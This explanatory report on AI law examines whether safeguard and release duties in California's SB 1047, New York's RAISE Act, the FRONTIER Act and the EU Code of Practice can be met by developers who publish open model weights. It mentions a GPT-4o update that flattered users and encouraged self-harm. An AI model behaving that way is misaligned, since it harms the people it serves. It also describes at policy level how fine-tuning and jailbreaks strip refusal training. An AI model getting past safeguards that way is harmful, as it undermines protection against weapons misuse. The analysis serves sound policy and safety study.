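# Can legal duties to prevent weapons misuse be met for open-weight AI models?

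## What the legal duties require and what changes when weights are published

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama, the DeepSeek models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. Since 2024, lawmakers in California, New York, Washington and Brussels have proposed or adopted duties for the developers of the most capable models. Several of these duties concern help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Critics object that some of the duties amount to a de facto release ban, because no developer who publishes weights could comply with them.

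Suppose a company publishes a model trained to refuse questions about weapons. A stranger downloads it, trains it a little further until the refusals stop, and posts the altered copy under a new name. A regulator later asks whether the company kept effective safeguards against weapons use. The company's own version still refuses, but the company cannot change or recall the altered copy. Whether it broke the law depends on how the duty is worded, which varies considerably between legal texts.

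### Weights and safeguards

Developers train a model in stages. The first, pretraining, is long and expensive. The model processes trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), and its weights are adjusted until it predicts text well. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of the field, that a model gains most of its core knowledge at this stage. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on new data, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Developers use it to teach the model to follow instructions and to decline some of them.

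Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it further. Legal texts call any change to a model after its original training a "post-training modification". They call a copy or altered version a "derivative", and a law may still hold the original developer responsible for it.

Many companies keep a model's weights on their servers and give users access through an API, a connection that carries requests to the model and returns its answers. The company can then screen requests and answers with filters and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns of use. These safeguards are not in the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Some developers publish filter models alongside their main ones, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian. These filters help businesses that want a safe product, but anyone running the model can leave them out.

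Refusal training, by contrast, changes the weights, so every copy of them includes it. But *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people in policy, describes it as a thin layer of behaviour on top of knowledge that remains in the model, so a person who removes the refusals can get at that knowledge. Users of closed models sometimes get past refusals too, with cleverly worded prompts known as jailbreaks, but the refusal training stays in place and the company can strengthen it. Developers who want a sturdier safeguard in the weights can try to build in tamper resistance, which means making it take more effort, data and computing to undo a safeguard by altering the model. They can also use pretraining data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it.

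### What the developer loses on release

A company that serves a model through an API can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. Once the weights are public, people can run the model on their own hardware, and the developer generally can't see how they use it. A cloud service that hosts an open model may keep some records, but those belong to the host.

The developer also loses the power to repair or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models.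 A developer can remove a download page, which makes a model harder to find, but existing copies keep working and their owners can share them.

Developers who publish a model's weights also lose control over how it is modified. People have published thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken safeguards by accident. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so safeguards can only increase the resources needed to remove them.

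People may alter and redistribute an open-weight model several times, often in different countries, before it reaches the person who misuses it. This makes it hard to trace a harmful copy's history and harder to assign responsibility for it, which matters for any law that covers derivative models.

The difference between open-weight and closed models is not absolute. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, and researchers have weakened safeguards that way too. The developer of an open-weight model can also stage its release by giving a limited group access and monitoring their use before publishing the weights. But staging only delays the loss of control, and the developer must still do all its work on the model itself before publication.

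Much of the value of open models comes from this same loss of control. The release of DeepSeek's R1, for instance, let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier without asking permission. Casper and colleagues say they are unsure how much open weights add to the danger that closed models already pose. Policy writers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and public sources already allow.

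### Four kinds of duty

Recent bills count publishing a model's weights as deploying it. The June 2025 text of the New York State Senate's *RAISE Act* (2025) defines "deploy" to include making a model foreseeably available to others for modification or copying. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a very similar definition; it has been in committee since July 2026, according to LegiScan, a service that tracks legislation. The duties therefore apply when the weights are released, but they differ in what they require of the developer.

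The strictest possible duty would require the developer to guarantee that the model cannot give dangerous help, whatever anyone does to it. Lawmakers rarely go that far. An early draft of California's SB 1047 came close, requiring a developer seeking an exemption to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or could gain one through later modification. Whether a developer can meet such a duty is a technical question about the worst case. If determined strangers can remove any safeguard, refusal training cannot satisfy the duty, and a developer could publish weights only for a model too weak to be dangerous even after someone has altered it.

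A duty of care governs a developer's conduct. The New York State Senate text requires a large developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", and other texts require reasonable care, meaning the precautions that a sensible developer would take. The wording of a duty of care can be close to that of a guarantee. The sponsors of SB 1047 replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" because, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, developers could not foresee every harm. If a stranger alters a copy of the model, whether the developer has met its duty of care depends on what it knew about such copies and what it did about them.

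That is hard to apply because common practice gives a court little to go on. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025. Six reported at least briefly on curating training data for safety. Only one, gpt-oss, came with a published test of what happens when someone fine-tunes the model toward misuse, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues caution that silence in a report does not prove that a developer did nothing. Still, a court that measured care by what most developers document would require little. It might require much more if it asked what a careful developer could have done. If cheap fine-tuning can remove every available safeguard, the court might conclude that a careful developer would have kept the weights private, and the duty of care would then effectively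 ban the release of that model's weights.

The New York text also covers harm by an intervening person, which counts against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through different design, security or safety measures. Thousands of models with their refusals removed are already in circulation, so a developer would struggle to claim that fine-tuning as such was unforeseeable. It would have a better chance of arguing that a weapons attack was not a probable consequence, or that no better design existed.

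A release test requires the developer to make a judgment before it publishes anything. The same New York text forbids a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Under the *FRONTIER Act*, by contrast, mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) presents this standard, which is not a direct prohibition, as the benchmark for licensed outside organisations that would assess the very largest developers.

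Any developer can comply with a release test by not releasing the model. Whether a model passes depends on its capabilities as well as its safeguards. A weak model may pass easily without safeguards, but a very capable one may fail if users can overcome its refusals within an afternoon. The result also depends on the baseline used to judge risk. The U.S. House of Representatives bill excludes risk from information that the public can already find in similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A developer could not use that exclusion merely by pointing to a rival's open-weight model that gives the same answers.

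Duties to disclose and report are the lightest for a publisher of weights. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model they release, but a California State Assembly committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what they disclose. A developer whose safeguards are easy to remove can comply by describing its tests and precautions truthfully. The *FRONTIER Act* similarly calls for a new risk assessment and a published report when a model undergoes a "substantial modification", and it lists releasing the weights of a previously closed model as an example.

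A developer that publishes its model's weights can comply with an incident-reporting duty and still have almost nothing to report. The New York text gives a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning of it, but a developer that cannot see how people use its model will learn of few incidents.

A single law may contain several of these duties. The New York text combines appropriate safeguards, a release test, a published safety protocol and incident reports, so a developer could meet one duty and breach another with the same model.

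### Biological weapons and the lag behind closed models

The weapons clauses usually name chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The New York text lists them first in its definition of critical harm, which requires at least one hundred deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars in damage. Biological weapons get most of the attention, partly because developers have raised the risk themselves. *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, a statement from the sponsor's office on the New York bill, cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices.

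Researchers have also built tests of practical know-how in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes one called VCT, a set of 322 scenario questions that virologists wrote about working in a virology laboratory. It is a proxy benchmark, which measures knowledge related to weapons work because testing weapons work directly would be dangerous. A high score is a reason for concern, but it falls well short of showing that a model's user could build a weapon.

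How soon these duties matter for open-weight models depends on how far such models trail the best closed ones. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimate that the lag averaged four months from January to late May 2026. They used Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The average difference in score was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

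Four months is probably an underestimate. The lag is six months if an open-weight model must outscore the closed model rather than come within the margin of error. Edwards and Emberson add that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that companies with closed models do not always release their best ones. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although it warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap when the outside services that host open models run them badly.

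Most estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on a single skill fall between four and seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in its own cyber tests, compared with six to ten months previously. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. None of these estimates measures biological knowledge separately, so the lag in biology, the field that most concerns lawmakers, could be shorter or longer.

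## California's SB 1047 and the charge that it would have banned open release

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. California's legislature passed it at the end of August, but it never became law. Before passing it, legislators rewrote its safeguard duty several times, partly in response to complaints from publishers of open-weight models. Some of the early wording would have been nearly impossible for those publishers to comply with. The final wording was milder, but it still left the original developer responsible for most of the altered copies that other people might make.

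The bill applied only to very large models, mainly those whose training had taken more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Legislators later added a requirement that this computing power cost more than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth as many operations, so the dispute was mostly about models that nobody had built yet.

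### The spring versions

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) centred on "hazardous capability". A model had such a capability if people could use it to enable a mass-casualty chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a few other harms of similar gravity, and if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model. A capability counted "even if the hazardous capability would not manifest but for fine tuning" and other changes by outside experts trying to demonstrate it. Refusal training did not help a developer under that definition, since the experts could train the refusals away.

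A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination" before training began. This required the near-guarantee described earlier, plus a margin for safety. A developer could also qualify by showing that its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one that had already qualified. A developer trying to build the most capable model yet could not use this second route.

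A developer that could not make the determination had to have cybersecurity protections against theft, misuse and "unsafe modification" of the model. It also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, including of "all copies and derivative models" on computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". The bill did not specify which person, and if it meant anyone, a developer that had published its weights could not have complied.

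By 16 April, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had made the determination optional and renamed it the "limited duty exemption". A developer without the exemption had to put "reasonable safeguards and requirements" in place before releasing its model. These had to prevent people from using the hazardous capabilities of the model or a derivative to cause a critical harm, and from using the model "to create a derivative model that was used to cause a critical harm".

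The word "reasonable" gave developers some leeway in that clause, but a later clause gave them less. It required them to keep re-evaluating their safeguards, as reasonably necessary to ensure that "the covered model or its users cannot remove or bypass" them. A company can work towards that aim for a model on its own servers, but not for weights that other people have downloaded. If Casper and colleagues are right about fine-tuning, developers could not have achieved it before release either. The charge of a de facto release ban was therefore fair against this version of the bill, at least for any model that could not get the exemption.

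### The June amendments

By early June legislators had softened the exemption so that a developer needed "reasonable assurance" that its model lacked hazardous capabilities, which the bill specified did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The Assembly committee then proposed to abolish the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to write a safety protocol and assess the model's risks. The duties would depend on whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, and the bill would no longer use the separate concept of a hazardous capability.

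The committee also reworded the protection clause to require developers to prevent "unsafe post-training modifications" of the covered model and of all derivatives "controlled by the developer". On the natural reading, this did not cover a copy on a downloader's computer, because the amended bill defined an unmodified copy as a derivative and the developer would not control that one. The phrase "unsafe post-training modifications" also appears in a list of cybersecurity protections, next to unauthorised access, although read alone it sounds like a requirement to make weights tamper-proof.

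In other respects, the committee made the bill stricter. The previous version exempted derivative models from most requirements, even if they belonged to the original developer. A developer could have copied its own model onto new hardware and claimed that the copy was exempt. The committee closed this loophole by making developers responsible for "covered models and covered model derivatives."

It also made the release test stricter. Earlier versions required a developer to "refrain from" releasing a model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The committee consulted a dictionary and worried that "refrain" might only require a developer to try its best not to release the model, so it substituted an outright prohibition. Critics who feared a release ban could cite that change, although the prohibition still applied only where the risk was unreasonable.

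### The enrolled text

The Senate gave the bill its final vote on 29 August. The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version sent to the governor, required a developer to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" before making a model available to the public. The safeguards had to prevent both the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

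A separate clause prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm. The June wording had been "can cause or enable". Many capable models can contribute to a catastrophe in some imaginable chain of events, so changing "can" to "will" shifted the test towards likelihood. Adding "materially" ruled out trivial contributions.

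The wording about users being unable to remove or bypass safeguards was gone, leaving only a duty to re-evaluate the safeguards every year. But the protocol had to describe how the developer's tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications. A developer planning to publish its weights could have met that requirement by fine-tuning its own model toward misuse and recording the results.

SB 1047 required developers to protect derivatives from unsafe modification, be able to shut them down and cover them in incident reports, but it limited these duties to derivatives "controlled by the developer", or used very similar wording. The duty to implement appropriate safeguards and the prohibition on release referred simply to derivatives, without that limit. Because the drafters included the limit in some clauses but not others, a court would have had good reason to conclude that the omission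 was deliberate. A stranger's altered copy would then have counted when the court asked whether the original developer had taken reasonable care, and whether it should have released the model at all.

### Who would have answered for a fine-tuned copy

The first versions of the bill set no limit on this responsibility. They counted any modified copy as a derivative of the original and excluded only models trained entirely independently. Wiener then announced that the original developer would not be liable for a copy fine-tuned with more than 25 per cent of the computing power used for the original training.

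Jeremy Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, showed how little that would have helped. Howard, a researcher at Answer.AI, compared Qwen 2 72B, an open-weight model from China, with Dolphin, a version fine-tuned for about 0.03 per cent of the original training time. Qwen 2 said Taiwan had never been a country, while Dolphin called it a sovereign state whose status was in dispute. Qwen 2 dismissed reports of detention camps in Xinjiang as lies, while Dolphin described the detention of an estimated one million people or more. Dolphin would have needed roughly 800 times as much training to cross the 25 per cent threshold, so the bill would have held Qwen's developers responsible for Dolphin's answers if it had covered a model of that size.

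Howard's example, which concerns political opinions, shows how cheaply a stranger can change what a model will say, but not how much it would cost to teach a model dangerous information it lacks. For refusal training, what matters is the cost of changing what the model will say, because a model that refuses may still contain the dangerous information.

The Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed amount of 3 × 10^25 operations, 30 per cent of the minimum for a covered model. Anyone who used at least that much computing power to fine-tune a model would become the developer of a new covered model. Below that threshold, the committee noted, the original developer was responsible for guaranteeing the model's safety, and it added, "It is not clear that this is possible."

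To explain its doubt, the committee cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI had also told customers that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. That is one token of fine-tuning for every 65 million tokens of original training. A change in behaviour is not yet a dangerous capability, and the committee did not claim that it was, but its analysis accepted much of the critics' account of the technology. Its remedy was to let a new state body adjust the threshold from 2027, as evidence emerged about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe.

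The enrolled text kept the fixed compute threshold and added a cost threshold. A fine-tuned copy became a covered model in its own right only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the computing power cost more than $10 million. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, went through the final text clause by clause in his *Guide to SB 1047*. He explained that anyone whose fine-tuning meets both thresholds is responsible for the new model, and that otherwise the original developer is responsible.

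The clause that defines derivatives does not quite say this. It covers a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost that the developer reasonably assesses "exceeds ten million dollars". Read literally, the clause excludes a copy fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars, which would not be a new covered model either. Such a copy might still count as a derivative under another clause if its user had combined it with other software. It is very unlikely that legislators meant to cover expensive altered copies but leave out the cheapest and most common kind. Mowshowitz's reading fits the history of the rule better, but a developer's lawyers would surely have raised the literal wording in court.

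Mowshowitz read the $10 million threshold as relieving the original developer of responsibility only when someone else spent that much on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals costs a tiny fraction of that. The August amendments required a single developer to do all the fine-tuning that counted towards the threshold, so small changes by different people could not easily add up to it. Mowshowitz expected courts to see through people who split up the work to evade the rule. But when unconnected people alter a model in turn, as often happens with open-weight models, each stays below the threshold and the original developer remains responsible.

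The developer could not have used its licence to make downloaders bear its liability either, because the enrolled text voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. A licence could still have forbidden weapons work, and doing so might have counted as a sensible precaution.

### The argument that nobody could publish weights and comply

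Howard traced the whole problem to the bill's failure to distinguish releasing a model from deploying it. In his terms, releasing a model means handing over its weights and code, while deploying it means building and running a system that uses them, such as ChatGPT or a company's API. Weights do nothing until somebody deploys them, so any harm comes from a deployed system. Unlike a developer that only releases weights, the deployer can test that system in the setting where people will use it and put a human in charge of important decisions.

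He concluded that lawmakers should regulate the deployment of models but not their release. He read the June bill as defining an AI model so narrowly that it would have excluded nearly all large models. If legislators or courts widened the definition, he argued, the bill would block all development of large open models, because no developer could ensure the safety of a model that anyone could modify within hours on a modest computer.

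Other critics attacked the content of the duties. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, objected that experts dispute what such duties require. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI development, argued that no model could obtain the limited duty exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce similarly complained, in a letter that the Assembly committee quoted, that a developer had to decide whether its model qualified for the exemption before training it, but could only find out by training it. The Chamber also objected that the shutdown duty and liability for uses beyond a developer's control would discourage companies from publishing weights.

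These objections support one another. The bill left the original developer responsible for changes it could neither prevent nor observe, and there was no accepted test for whether the developer's safeguards were good enough. A cautious company would therefore have kept its weights private, even though the bill did not require it to.

### What the replies settled

The enrolled text fully resolves the objection about shutdown, because its final definition covers only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Legislators had first tried to exclude models distributed under standard, non-negotiated licences, as most open-weight models are, but the Chamber called that wording unnecessarily difficult to interpret. Mowshowitz pointed out that the final definition gave open-weight models an advantage, since their developers did not have to be able to shut down copies they no longer controlled.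 He added that this could be a serious danger in practice, because nobody would be able to shut down every copy in an emergency.

The June amendments also removed the exemption, so the objection to it no longer applied. That objection had been weaker against the bill as a whole. The Chamber claimed that the rule prevented developers from training frontier models altogether, but a developer without the exemption could still train a model if it carried out the other duties. The enrolled text removed the remaining circularity by letting developers train and evaluate a model before the release duties applied. In return, developers could no longer avoid the duties by qualifying a covered model as harmless in advance.

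The enrolled text only partly addressed Ng's objection. It told courts to judge reasonable care by factors including the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A developer also had to consider industry best practice and guidance from federal standards bodies. Mowshowitz argued that such vagueness is normal because American negligence law relies on the word "reasonable", and that the alternatives are a rigid government checklist or liability for any harm regardless of care.

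That is a good defence of the standard in general, but it helps publishers of weights less than other developers. A court would also have compared the developer's protocol with those of "developers of comparably powerful models", and the bill did not distinguish open models from closed ones. The most powerful rivals might well have been closed models whose owners screened every request. The publisher of an open model would have had to persuade the court not to fault it for omitting precautions that are impossible with open weights.

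Howard's proposal did not make it into the bill. He later added a note to his article saying that, according to the Assembly committee's staff, the problems he found came from an error in a definition that the drafters had meant to describe systems. In the enrolled text, that definition does describe artificial intelligence in general as a "system", but the duties still apply to models. They apply when a developer makes a model "available for commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use", which plainly includes publishing its weights.

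There was a reason for the bill to cover release and not only deployment. Rules on deployment work for businesses that want to obey the law, but someone who fine-tunes a model to get help with a biological weapon is already committing far more serious offences than running an unlicensed AI system, and is unlikely to install the monitoring that Howard recommends. The original developer may be the last law-abiding party with a chance to prevent the misuse. Even so, the developer may have no effective way to do so, which was Howard's other point, and the bill's wording could not settle that.

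Mowshowitz rejected as false the claim that the bill effectively killed open models because anyone can fine-tune any system to do harm. He wrote that a developer would be liable only if the harm came from its own failure to take reasonable care and the attacker could not have caused it by other means. On his reading, Meta would have no problem under the bill if people could have caused the same harm without its Llama models, even if nothing Meta did could stop them from misusing Llama.

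The bill's text supports much of this, but he put it too broadly. The exclusion for harm that was possible anyway covered only information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. A developer could not invoke it on the ground that another covered model gave the same answers, or that an attacker had some other route that did not depend on public information. The prohibition on release applied whenever the risk was unreasonable, and it did not mention reasonable care. A developer could have used the best existing safeguards and still faced an unreasonable risk if fine-tuning defeated them and the underlying model was dangerous enough. Perhaps a court would have treated the two standards as one, since negligence law usually defines careless conduct by the unreasonable risk it creates, but the bill set them out as separate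 duties.

Mowshowitz accepted that if a developer could not take reasonable care and still publish, "the model or its weights might now not be released" until someone solved the problem. He thought this was right, and that any extra burden on open models would reflect the extra danger they posed. He also argued that such a developer would be unwise to publish even under existing law, because victims could already sue it for negligence. He and the critics were closer than their tone suggested on whether the bill would have prevented some releases, which is a separate question from whether preventing them was justified.

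So the enrolled bill did not forbid open release in general. If a covered model gave no serious help with weapons, even after hostile fine-tuning, its developer could have published the weights after completing the required tests and documents. For a model that did become seriously dangerous after cheap fine-tuning, the bill would probably have worked as a ban on open release until better safeguards existed. For models between these two cases, developers would have had to guess how a court would weigh a small chance of an enormous harm. The Chamber had complained about this uncertainty, and none of the amendments resolved it.

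The final enforcement terms would have softened the bill's effect. The April version would have let the attorney general seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation, even if no one had been harmed. The enrolled version based the penalty on the cost of computing power alone, and it required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety before a breach of the safety duties could be penalised. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $10 million, plus damages.

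The attorney general could also have asked a court to block a release. For open weights, the court would have had to act before release, because the weights cannot be recalled afterwards. But the bill gave the developer up to 30 days after release to submit its first statement of compliance. To act in time, the attorney general would have had to rely on the safety protocol, which the developer had to publish before training, or on a warning from an employee.

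### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). He objected, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored the risk of the settings where people used them. Under it, small models in high-risk settings would escape regulation, while large models doing harmless work would be overregulated.

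These reasons apply equally to open and closed models, and none of them is that the bill would have banned open release. Newsom's preference for looking at how people use a model resembles Howard's. But Howard wanted to spare those who publish weights, whereas acting on Newsom's complaint about small models would, if anything, bring more developers under regulation, including some whose open-weight models were far too small for SB 1047 to cover.

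## The EU Code of Practice and safeguards that must withstand fine-tuning

SB 1047 never took effect, but since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, whether or not they publish the weights. The Act describes these duties in general terms. The expectation that safeguards should withstand fine-tuning comes from a voluntary code of practice written to help companies comply.

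### How the Code relates to the Act

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report drawing on European Commission guidance, some open-source models are exempt from parts of the documentation duty, but their developers still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

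The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than a set amount of computing power. A large open-weight model can therefore fall under the stricter rules even if it is several months behind the leading models and might not meet that definition on its own.

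Those stricter rules are in Article 55. The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by deliberately looking for weaknesses and ways to misuse it, and must assess and reduce the risks it poses. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. All of these duties still apply if the model is released under an open licence.

The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, turns these duties into detailed commitments. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as an adequate voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. Only one of its three chapters, on safety and security, concerns Article 55. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Act does not oblige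 companies to sign, but those that don't must still comply with Article 55 and show this in some other way.

### The decision to release

Under Commitment 4, a signatory may go ahead with developing, supplying or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. That judgment always includes weapons risks, because chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks are together one of four risks that the Code requires every signatory to consider.

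The Code lets each signatory set its own criteria for acceptable risk. For weapons, these must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. A signatory could, for example, set one tier for models that save experts time and another for models that let novices do experts' work. It must justify its tiers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A signatory could choose lenient tiers and hope the AI Office accepts them.

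The developer must also leave a safety margin that allows for safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". A developer who publishes weights has to treat this as a real possibility. If the developer relies on refusal training to justify release, the margin has to cover a copy of the model that never refuses.

Measure 4.2 requires a developer to reduce a model's risk before proceeding if that risk is unacceptable or soon will be. The options it lists are to keep the model off the market, restrict access through licences or usage rules, withdraw it, or recall it. All of these can work for a model on the company's own servers. For open-weight models, the only fully effective option is not to release the weights, because existing copies keep working after a withdrawal and a stricter licence deters only people who respect licences.

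These steps apply "as necessary", so publishing weights does not breach Measure 4.2 merely because nobody can recall them. But the developer gives up most of its remedies at release, which makes it harder to meet the measure's requirement that risks "are and will remain acceptable". A company that hosts its model can keep reviewing that judgment and tighten its filters when attackers improve, whereas one that publishes weights has to anticipate what people will be able to do with them using later fine-tuning methods and tools. The Code sets no fixed period for that forecast.

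Signatories to the Code have to finalise their general safety framework at least two weeks before a release, but the report that justifies releasing a particular model is due only by the time of release. A signatory acting in good faith may submit the full report up to 15 business days later if it promptly sends its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office might therefore first read the case for publishing a model's weights when anyone can already download them, and SB 1047 left a similar gap.

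### Two readings of Measure 5.1

Measure 5.1 is the part of the Code most directly relevant to open weights. It calls for appropriate safety mitigations, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Signatories must choose them "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy".

Several of the Code's example mitigations, such as filters, monitoring and staged access, do little once the weights are public. Refusal training and filtered training data affect every copy, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that people can get around data filtering and similar measures by adding the missing knowledge through fine-tuning or while using the model.

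The phrase about release strategy does not make clear whether releasing a model's weights openly lowers or raises the standard for its safeguards. A publisher could argue that it lowers the standard. Because the publisher cannot screen requests or close accounts, an appropriate safeguard would be the best one it can build into the weights, even if a determined person can remove it. The phrase could also mean that the safeguards in open weights must be stronger than those of a closed model, because there are no other protections.

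The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how to interpret a different part of the Code, Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose, along with the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (the idea that a provision should have practical effect). Applied to Measure 5.1, these methods mostly support the stricter reading.

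The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Existing best practice may be enough for that, or a developer may have to go beyond the state of the art. Doing as well as any other developer is therefore not a complete defence if the risk is still unacceptable. It would have been a much better defence under SB 1047's duty of reasonable care.

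The rest of the Code supports the same conclusion. An appendix lists both "release and distribution strategies" and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as possible sources of systemic risk. Where the drafters wanted to relax a duty for open weights, they said so explicitly, as in Commitment 6. They also allowed small companies simpler ways to comply, but they gave publishers of weights no similar general concession.

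The Code's purpose also matters, since the drafters wanted every measure interpreted in light of the aim to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A weapons attack would do the same damage whether the attacker used a downloaded model or a hosted one. Fine-tuning attacks are mainly a problem for open-weight models, so if the developers of those models could discount such attacks, the Code's reference to them would have the least effect on the models most at risk.

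The one good argument left for the lenient reading is that the Act is also meant to support innovation. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning defeats any safeguard, requiring complete robustness would turn a rule about safeguards into an unwritten ban on release. Proportionality does not support the lenient reading, because the Code measures it against the risk and does not lower the standard when a developer finds it technically hard to meet.

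Most of this objection is met by the word "sufficiently", because how robust a safeguard has to be depends on what would happen if it failed. A model that gives no serious help with weapons even after hostile fine-tuning can pass with weak refusals, or arguably with none. But if a model is dangerous without its refusals and they can be removed cheaply, a signatory cannot honestly satisfy Measure 5.1 and the release test together and still publish the weights. This is a de facto release ban, but only for models of that kind.

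So the stricter reading is the better one, although "raising the bar" describes it loosely, because the acceptable level of risk is the same for open and closed models. A developer that publishes weights has to meet that level with safeguards inside the model alone, whereas the developer of a hosted model can also use filters and account checks. The phrase about release strategy may help some closed developers, because a company that keeps its weights private and offers no fine-tuning has less reason to worry about fine-tuning attacks by its customers.

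### Testing a model as an attacker would alter it

Appendix 3 of the Code requires signatories to test their models by drawing out capabilities at least as well as the people who might misuse them could in the scenarios under study, and it includes fine-tuning among the techniques. If a realistic attacker could fine-tune the weights, the developer must do so first in testing. This is in effect a malicious fine-tuning test, though the Code does not use that term. Testers also need suitable access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most such work.

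A separate part of the appendix covers tests of the safeguards, "including under adversarial pressure". The more the decision to release relies on the safeguards, the more thorough these tests must be. If a developer wants to publish weights and finds that its model stays below its danger tier even after hostile fine-tuning, it does not need the refusals to hold and can test them lightly. If the model would exceed the tier without safeguards, the developer must show, using state-of-the-art attacks, that people with the relevant skills could not undo them. It must also consider how likely the safeguards are to weaken in future.

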